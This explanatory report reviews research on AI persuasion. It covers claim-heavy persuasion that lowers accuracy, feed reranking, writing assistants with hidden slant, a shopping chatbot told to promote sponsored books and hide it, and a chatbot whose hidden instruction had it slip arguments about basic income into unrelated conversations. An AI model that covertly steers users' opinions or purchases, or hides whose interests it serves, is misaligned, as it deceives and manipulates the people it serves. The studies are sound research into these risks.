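| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Picking the most promising draft reply (Llama models) | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |

Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies, but it also made their claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. A model that has to supply 25 factual claims about a local policy in a few minutes may run out of true ones that support its side.

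The researchers also estimated the effect of a campaign using a chatbot that combined the most persuasive options. The chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot in the study. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

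The evidence suggests that falsehoods are a side effect of such a chatbot making so many claims, rather than what makes it persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues explicitly told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The increase in false claims was small, though, so this was a weak test of whether deliberate fabrication persuades.

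If this is right, a developer could make a chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive. The third row of the table shows higher accuracy with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. However, a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to do this. Listeners don't penalise false claims they can't recognise, so the developer has to make accuracy a separate goal.

A fair assessment also compares the chatbot with whatever the person would otherwise have heard. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing political advocacy is often selective or misleading, so a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could leave some people better informed and others worse informed.

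### Finding an argument is harder than following it

There is also a theoretical reason to expect an advantage for whoever can do more computing. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, describes a persuader who has a stock of facts and can reveal any selection of them, *R*. The listener updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The persuader succeeds if the listener's belief in a conclusion *E*, after learning *R*, reaches some threshold *p*:

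P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

Wojtowicz's theorem is that deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete. This means a proposed selection is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Suppose a campaigner for a bus lane has 30 facts. Each resolves some of a resident's doubts but also raises a small new worry, so the campaigner needs a short list that resolves every doubt. The fact that looks best alone may add nothing if two others on the list already resolve the same doubts. There are more than a billion possible selections. Checking any one is easy, because the campaigner only needs to tick off the doubts and count the facts.

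The resident only has to follow a list that somebody else has put together, which is easier than making one. Wojtowicz argues that this difference in effort helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public. They could have built the case themselves, but it would have taken too much work.

The theorem is true, but the proof as written contains a mistake. It starts from exact cover, a puzzle in which the solver must choose groups so that every item is in exactly one chosen group. One step relies on the false claim that if no item belongs to all the chosen groups, no two of them overlap. The groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample, since each pair shares an item but no item is in all three. The proof can be repaired by starting instead from set cover, another problem known to be this hard. Finding a short list that answers every doubt, as in the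 bus lane example, is a version of set cover, and this problem can be translated into Wojtowicz's model without the faulty step.

Each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections, so if two systems both try every selection, one that works a thousand times faster can handle only ten more facts in the same time. Even Critch's factor of 10 million would add only 23. Any real persuader, human or AI, has to rely on shortcuts, and the theorem doesn't show whose shortcuts are better.

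It also describes only the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. Someone who wants a set of test results to look good can report the highest ones, without searching through combinations.

The model also assumes an idealised listener who calculates perfectly, believes every fact and never wonders what the persuader has left out. Real people get bored, distrust the source and misremember, and they can be persuaded by things that aren't true. The persuader in the model knows exactly how the listener will respond to each selection of facts, whereas a chatbot has to estimate this.

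The experiments on claim density suggest that a persuader could take the cruder approach of making many claims instead of searching for the best ones. A persuader with room for 37 claims doesn't have to choose as carefully as a debater with room for five, provided that the weaker claims do little harm.

### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer the same questions again. Among those who did, a median of 10 months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 after a median of four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

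The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who return to a survey after 10 months may differ from those who don't. But the result fits the levers experiments, in which between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the loss seems to happen within weeks.

The decline has several possible explanations, so it doesn't show why claims persuade. People may have been impressed by the number of claims rather than convinced by their content. They may also have forgotten facts they understood and accepted at the time, or met opposing arguments in the following months.

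A short-lived effect can still matter if the person acts soon, for example when the conversation takes place the day before an election or a purchase. A persuader available every day could also repeat the conversation before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repetition would maintain the effect or add to it.

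## What happens when a system changes what a person sees instead of arguing?

A system can shape a person's information environment in several ways without making any claims of its own. This table gives examples for someone following a dispute over a new bus lane:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Ranking | A feed puts posts by angry drivers above posts by bus passengers |
| Omission | A summary of the plan leaves out the results of a successful trial |
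| Order | A chatbot's answer starts with the objections and reaches the benefits in the fourth paragraph |
| Timing | A notification about the lane arrives while the person is stuck in traffic |
| Default suggestion | A consultation form opens with "I object" already selected |
| Completed sentence | The person types "The bus lane will" and a writing assistant offers "make congestion worse" |
| Choice of sources | A chatbot relies on a motoring group's website and ignores the council's figures |

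Everything the person reads may still be accurate.

### How order changes what people read

Suppose a feed contains ten posts about the bus lane, five for it and five against. The reader always reads the first post and, after each one, has an 80% chance of going on to the next. The chance of reading the post in position *k* is then 0.8 to the power of *k* − 1. The table compares three ways of ordering the same ten posts:

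| Position | Chance of being read | Alternating | Last post moved to the top | All opponents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | For | Against | Against |
| 2 | 80% | Against | For | Against |
| 3 | 64% | For | Against | Against |
| 4 | 51% | Against | For | Against |
| 5 | 41% | For | Against | Against |
| 6 | 33% | Against | For | For |
| 7 | 26% | For | Against | For |
| 8 | 21% | Against | For | For |
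| 9 | 17% | For | Against | For |
| 10 | 13% | Against | For | For |
| **Average number read: for** | | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| **Average number read: against** | | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The reader reads about 4.5 posts in every case. With alternating posts, 44% of what they read is against the lane. Moving a single post from the bottom to the top raises this to 56%, and putting all the opposing posts first raises it to 75%. The system has removed no posts, so anyone who scrolls to the end will find all ten.

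The effect of the order depends on how soon people stop reading. Someone who reads all ten posts sees five from each side, whatever the order. Someone with only a 50% chance of going on after each post reads about two on average, and if the opponents' posts come first, 97% of that reading is against the lane. These numbers are invented and describe only what people read. Experiments would have to test whether it changes their opinions.

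### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

The best-known experiments on social media feeds took place during the 2020 US election, and their results appeared in 2023. Academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. This substantially changed the political content these users saw, and they used the platforms less. Yet the researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation. A related Facebook experiment changed how much people saw from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

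Many readers took these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. But the chronological feed experiment only tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects of switching, in percentage points:

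| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people. Switching it on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction across all the questions on policy and current events combined. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

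The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one. News organisations' share was 27% in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. The algorithm reordered posts and added some from accounts the person did not follow.

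Switching the algorithm off may have had no effect because people who had moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. Those accounts would then appear in their chronological feeds too, which contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of use, as the Facebook and Instagram users in the Meta experiment did, therefore remains partly under its influence.

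The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from those who kept the default, for example by wanting more control. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for personality. X and Facebook also show people different material, and nobody has published a comparable experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had not been using it.

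### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so effects in opposite directions may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, targeted only posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. They worked without X's cooperation, using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it with the help of a language model. The details and figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

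The language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

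Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They did not test whether the effect lasted, so the result doesn't show that a week of reordering undoes three years of polarisation.

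Short surveys inside the feed showed a quicker response. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and almost 4 points less sadness, and the surveys found increases of about the same size among people who saw more. These effects were no longer detectable at the end of the experiment.

When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing. Others guessed changes that the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users basically "can't notice anything" about the reranking. Jia also said the team had removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship. Users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough.

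Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings towards the other party, while the X algorithm experiment did not. The results are compatible because the first study moved hostile posts, whereas switching to X's own algorithm also adds entertainment and removes news. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political content, so the effect may be smaller for those who rarely see politics.

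### Writing assistants that lean one way

Like a feed, a writing assistant can influence what people read, but it can also influence what they say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large experiment on this, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept its words one at a time by pressing a key.

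A hidden instruction told the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When people strongly argued the opposite, the model went along with them, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence. They made the assistant stick to its assigned view more than an ordinary one would because they wanted to find out what such a tool could do.

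Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. In ordinary persuasion somebody composes a message for an audience, whereas a language model may favour an opinion by accident and persuade people by making that opinion easier to write down.

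A follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 participants, tested whether the effect comes from the arguments themselves. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. An assistant that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. The arguments therefore seem to have more effect when they appear while people are writing, though people may also have read the list less carefully.

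Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. These people selected themselves, so they aren't strictly comparable with the control group. But people who reject every pro-testing suggestion are probably more opposed to testing than average, which makes the shift more surprising.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Most people who saw biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

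The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and others immediately afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear next to each biased suggestion to work. Neither experiment tested this, or whether the change in opinion lasted.

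The suggestions may work for several reasons. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or infer it from their own text as an outsider would. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. This last explanation would best explain the effect on people who accepted none of the suggestions.

Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas that they agreed with, so each decision was their own, but they could choose only from ideas that the assistant had offered. A person who agrees with three points in favour of testing and three against might write a one-sided essay because the assistant suggested only the three in favour. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

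A slanted text can also mislead its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of a writer and the writer's opinions. If an assistant makes many people's posts more favourable to testing, other users may overestimate how popular testing is, although no one has lied to them.

### A shop assistant with favourites

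Shoppers usually choose from a list that someone else has put together. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

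| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

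Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and in the search engine the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Gauthier and colleagues note that research on search rankings has found that order can influence both behaviour and political beliefs. Its effect depends on how people read, though. The chatbot displayed only five books for each search, and someone choosing a book for themselves may well look at all five.

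The large effect came from how the chatbot described the books. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it praised sponsored books much more often. But praise was so common that it couldn't explain who chose a sponsored book. The best predictors were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. For example, the chatbot might tell a reader who asks for a thriller that one book is gripping and that another is "a slower read that may not suit everyone". The experiment didn't control when the models used these techniques, so the link may not be causal.

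Only 22% of buyers noticed any bias when the chatbot openly promoted books, and 15% when it had instructions to hide the promotion. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. The accuracy figures give the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, and count people who noticed no bias as zero.

Labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly didn't bring choices back to 20%. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Its labels appeared in a chat where the same chatbot was still arguing for the products, so the result doesn't show how well people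 resist a labelled advertisement separate from the answer.

Participants could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three versions where the chatbot promoted books, by 3 points where it only placed them first, and by a negligible amount with the search engine. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. They may have liked their choice, but this doesn't show that it was as good for them as the book they would have found without the promotion.

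### Steering on purpose and as a side effect

The shopping experiment separates the effect of deliberate promotion from the effect of the format. When the chatbot placed sponsored books first but wasn't told to promote them, it described all books in much the same way. Telling it to promote them added 34 percentage points. The writing experiments also tested deliberate steering, since the researchers chose the assistant's position and made the model stick to it.

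Posts in X's algorithmic feed had about five times as many likes, on average, as those in its chronological feed, as one would expect if the algorithm was built to keep people engaged. People who switched to it did become more engaged with X. Their change in political opinion may have been a side effect, if conservative activists happened to write posts that attracted reactions. It may also reflect choices by the company, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that their results depend on the owner's preferences. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment can't show how much of the slant was intentional.

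The study of hostile posts suggests how such a side effect could arise. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A system that ranks by engagement could therefore spread hostility just by showing more political posts. Reordering the hostile posts had no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. A company that tracked only these figures would not have noticed that its users had become colder or warmer towards their opponents. The same finding suggests that the company could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

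### How large are these effects compared with open argument?

These experiments measured different things, so only rough comparisons are possible:

| What the system did | Effect | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly in a conversation of about 14 minutes | 13 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement | Immediately |
| Suggested sentences that favoured one side | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100 | After the writing task |
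| Moved hostile posts up or down for a week | 2 to 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale of warmth | The next day |
| Showed X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations | At the end |

The biased writing assistant had about as much effect as the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which argued openly. This is surprising because the assistant only offered to finish people's sentences. But the topics differed, and people may hold weaker opinions on standardised testing than on the monarchy. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how many arguments people saw.

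Feeds had smaller effects than conversation. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found after one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income. But a feed needs no special effort from the user. Participants in the study of hostile posts saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, while Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They cite evidence that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade, so reach may matter more for mass persuasion.

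One of the researchers behind the X experiment similarly says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects are small by the usual standards, but they emerged after only seven weeks, and people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Small effects don't necessarily add up, though. People may adjust to a slanted feed, stop paying attention to it or hear the other side elsewhere. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks, opinions barely moved.

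## How much persuasion happens in everyday use?

A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends on how many people receive a persuasive message from it and how much the message moves them:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

Suppose a chatbot can move people 12 points towards supporting a new bus lane. If every resident of a town talks to it about the lane, average support rises by 12 points. If only one resident in 50 does, it rises by about a quarter of a point.

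Most experiments on AI persuasion are survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Every participant receives the persuasive message, so the results show how much it moves people who receive it, but not how many people would receive one in everyday use. The problem is older than AI. Velez and colleagues cite a 1959 paper by the psychologist Carl Hovland, who tried to explain why experiments found larger attitude changes than surveys did.

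### How often does politics come up?

About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using one for information about the 2026 midterm elections, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Conversation records also suggest that opportunities for political persuasion are rare, at least outside election season. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about one conversation in 10,000, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

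Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of Claude use about elections or voting had risen about tenfold by Election Day, to more than 5%. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slanted answer could matter more there than in a widely discussed race.

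Other chatbots may get more political questions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a finding by Jonathan Nagler of New York University that between 5% and 18% of queries in data from Grok and ChatGPT were political. Here too, people asked for facts far more often than for a judgement.

AI summaries in search results reach many more people. About 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). A summary is usually too short for the sustained argument that makes chatbots persuasive in experiments, but it can influence people through what it includes and leaves out.

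### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues measured reach and effect in a setting close to ordinary use. In the summer of 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a new chatbot. It worked much like a commercial one, with web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid users to do everyday tasks with the new chatbot, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it.

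The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI).
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

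All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The study compares stealth persuasion, in which the AI works a position into conversations about other things, with overt persuasion, in which it argues for the position openly.

The hidden instruction was for the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, where it could add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation and only if they fitted naturally. Another model checked these additions, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

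The researchers chose UBI partly to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it is relevant to everyday worries about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the subject. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

Even so, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, or about two of the average user's 65. After five weeks, only a third of users had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That share nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, but four in ten users never encountered it. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot designed to persuade users on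 either topic would have had even fewer opportunities.

At the end, everyone answered three questions about UBI. Stealth persuasion had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation. The stealth effect was statistically significant by the researchers' test, but none of the seven earlier weekly surveys had detected it.

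### Rare messages or weak ones?

If rarity alone explained the small effect, the people whom the chatbot reached would have moved about as much as those who had an overt conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met an argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered UBI at all, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned it without clearly taking that side. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect per person reached:

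0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. If each person reached had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Limited reach therefore cut the average effect by about half, and the weaker effect on each person reached cut it to about a fifth of what remained.

This calculation assumes the hidden instruction changed opinions only through the conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. The confidence interval for the effect per person reached is 0.000 to 0.136, so even its upper end is far below 0.36.

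Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The sentences that named universal basic income (UBI) totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade by making many factual claims, since 54 words leave room for only a few.

The models were capable of more persuasion. In a test before the main experiment, with 1,000 people recruited online, one overt conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

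Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss whether social media is good for mental health with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue that it is. The immediate effect was about five times the stealth effect on UBI. The topics differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the whole conversation is about the subject in question. The effect was no longer detectable about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

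Some of the gap probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but people might have seen a stealth argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI within 24 hours of that survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of the overt effect. These people also used the chatbot differently from the rest, so timing may not be the only reason for the larger effect.

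The researchers found no sign that more mentions had a larger effect. They used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more. The difference was about one conversation in eight weeks, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if people encountered the arguments every day.

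### Why not argue harder?

A company could raise its topic more often or argue for longer, but users might leave. Even the restrained chatbot got slightly worse ratings than the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, users in the stealth group rated their chatbot 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it.

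These differences are small, and the stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying people to use it, and customers who can choose among several similar chatbots might switch over a small difference.

Overt argument was much easier to recognise. The overt conversation raised ratings of bias about ten times as much, in standard deviations, as eight weeks of stealth did. Velez and colleagues also used the overt instruction to generate new replies to 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention UBI. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth reply higher than the overt one in 67% of the pairs.

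Grok made claims about South Africa unprompted, so they could reach people who would never have asked about the subject. Users noticed the claims, and the episode became news. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode shows that a change to one widely used system can put a political claim in front of many people very quickly. We can't tell from it whether the claims changed anyone's mind, because users weren't randomly assigned to see them.

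### Could a determined company do better?

The UBI experiment tested one deliberately cautious method, so a company that wanted to change opinions might achieve more. The researchers added a paragraph of instructions to ordinary models and did not train them to persuade. The experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that such training can make at least some models more persuasive. A company could also make the chatbot's web searches favour sources on one side.

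The instruction told the model which side to argue, but did not tell it to choose arguments based on what it knew or could infer about the user. Tailoring adds little to the persuasive effect of a single political conversation, but it might help more when a chatbot has only two sentences to make its case. A longer relationship with the user might also help. The stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot before it began to persuade them and 0.021 among the rest, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

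The direction of the argument may also matter. The effect was 0.057 standard deviations on people who had opposed UBI and 0.022 on those who had supported it. The chatbot worked in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it, and its arguments against often began by acknowledging the benefits. The average effect therefore combines a stronger campaign for UBI with a weaker one against it.

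Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to keep talking to the chatbot and steered them towards economic topics. They also chose an issue without a clear party line, since both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. However, the researchers had told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary customers.

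A company could make up for having few openings to persuade users by slanting its chatbot's answers on many subjects to the left or right. Velez and colleagues argue that this would also give outsiders more chances to catch the slant, because they could ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. Such checks would work less well if the company slanted answers only for certain users.

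### What one percentage point could mean

A shift of 1 percentage point can decide a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote on a basic income, and without persuasion 4.95 million would vote yes and 5.05 million no. If 1% of all voters, or 100,000 people, switch from no to yes, the proposal wins by 5.05 million to 4.95 million.

This calculation is generous because it assumes every voter uses the same chatbot for eight weeks, about as often as people in the experiment did. If only one voter in five does, about 20,000 votes change sides, and the proposal still loses. Also, the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view, but a company that wanted a yes vote could gain votes only from people who weren't already planning to vote yes.

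The estimate of 1 point is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 10 million voters, that ranges from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained, so the result is consistent with no effect on the vote. The evidence for some effect comes from the three questions combined, which also capture people who become slightly more or less supportive without switching sides.

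Velez and colleagues compare the shift in opinion to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. Researchers have long described that effect as small, but campaigns still pay for advertisements. A stealth campaign would also cost a chatbot company little money, though it could drive users away.

### What happened in recent elections?

Chatbots can change how people intend to vote, at least when researchers arrange the conversation. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates during recent election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, apparently because the AI offered relevant facts and evidence. Although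 the elections were real, participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms had to seek out the voters they wanted to reach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he is "personally pretty against AI." Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

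One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted.

Even if everyone who replied had shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, as people do in the laboratory, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been only 0.2 points. The true average could be even lower, because people who reply to a campaign may already support it. But a few voters were evidently willing to talk, since an hour is about four times as long as a typical laboratory conversation.

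### Why is there so little sign of persuasion?

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive. An estimate by Chen and colleagues supports this. They put the cost of persuading one voter with AI at $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, even though a chatbot can write almost for free. Their estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which automated writing does little to reduce.

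Tadepalli goes further and concludes that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Participants in experiments volunteer for long conversations and may not hold strong views, while people outside experiments can ignore a message or distrust its source. Tadepalli cites several cases where an effect should have appeared. In the midterms, for example, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

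This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. Polls would already reflect the views of anyone persuaded before the pollsters called, so the comparison could reveal only persuasion after that. A polling error of four points can also have many other causes, and it is large enough to hide a substantial effect in either direction.

Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because they got hardly any replies from other people. These failures suggest that persuading people with ChatGPT was hard even for operators with few scruples about lying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had detected,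 and a successful one might be harder to find. The models of 2024 were also less persuasive than later ones.

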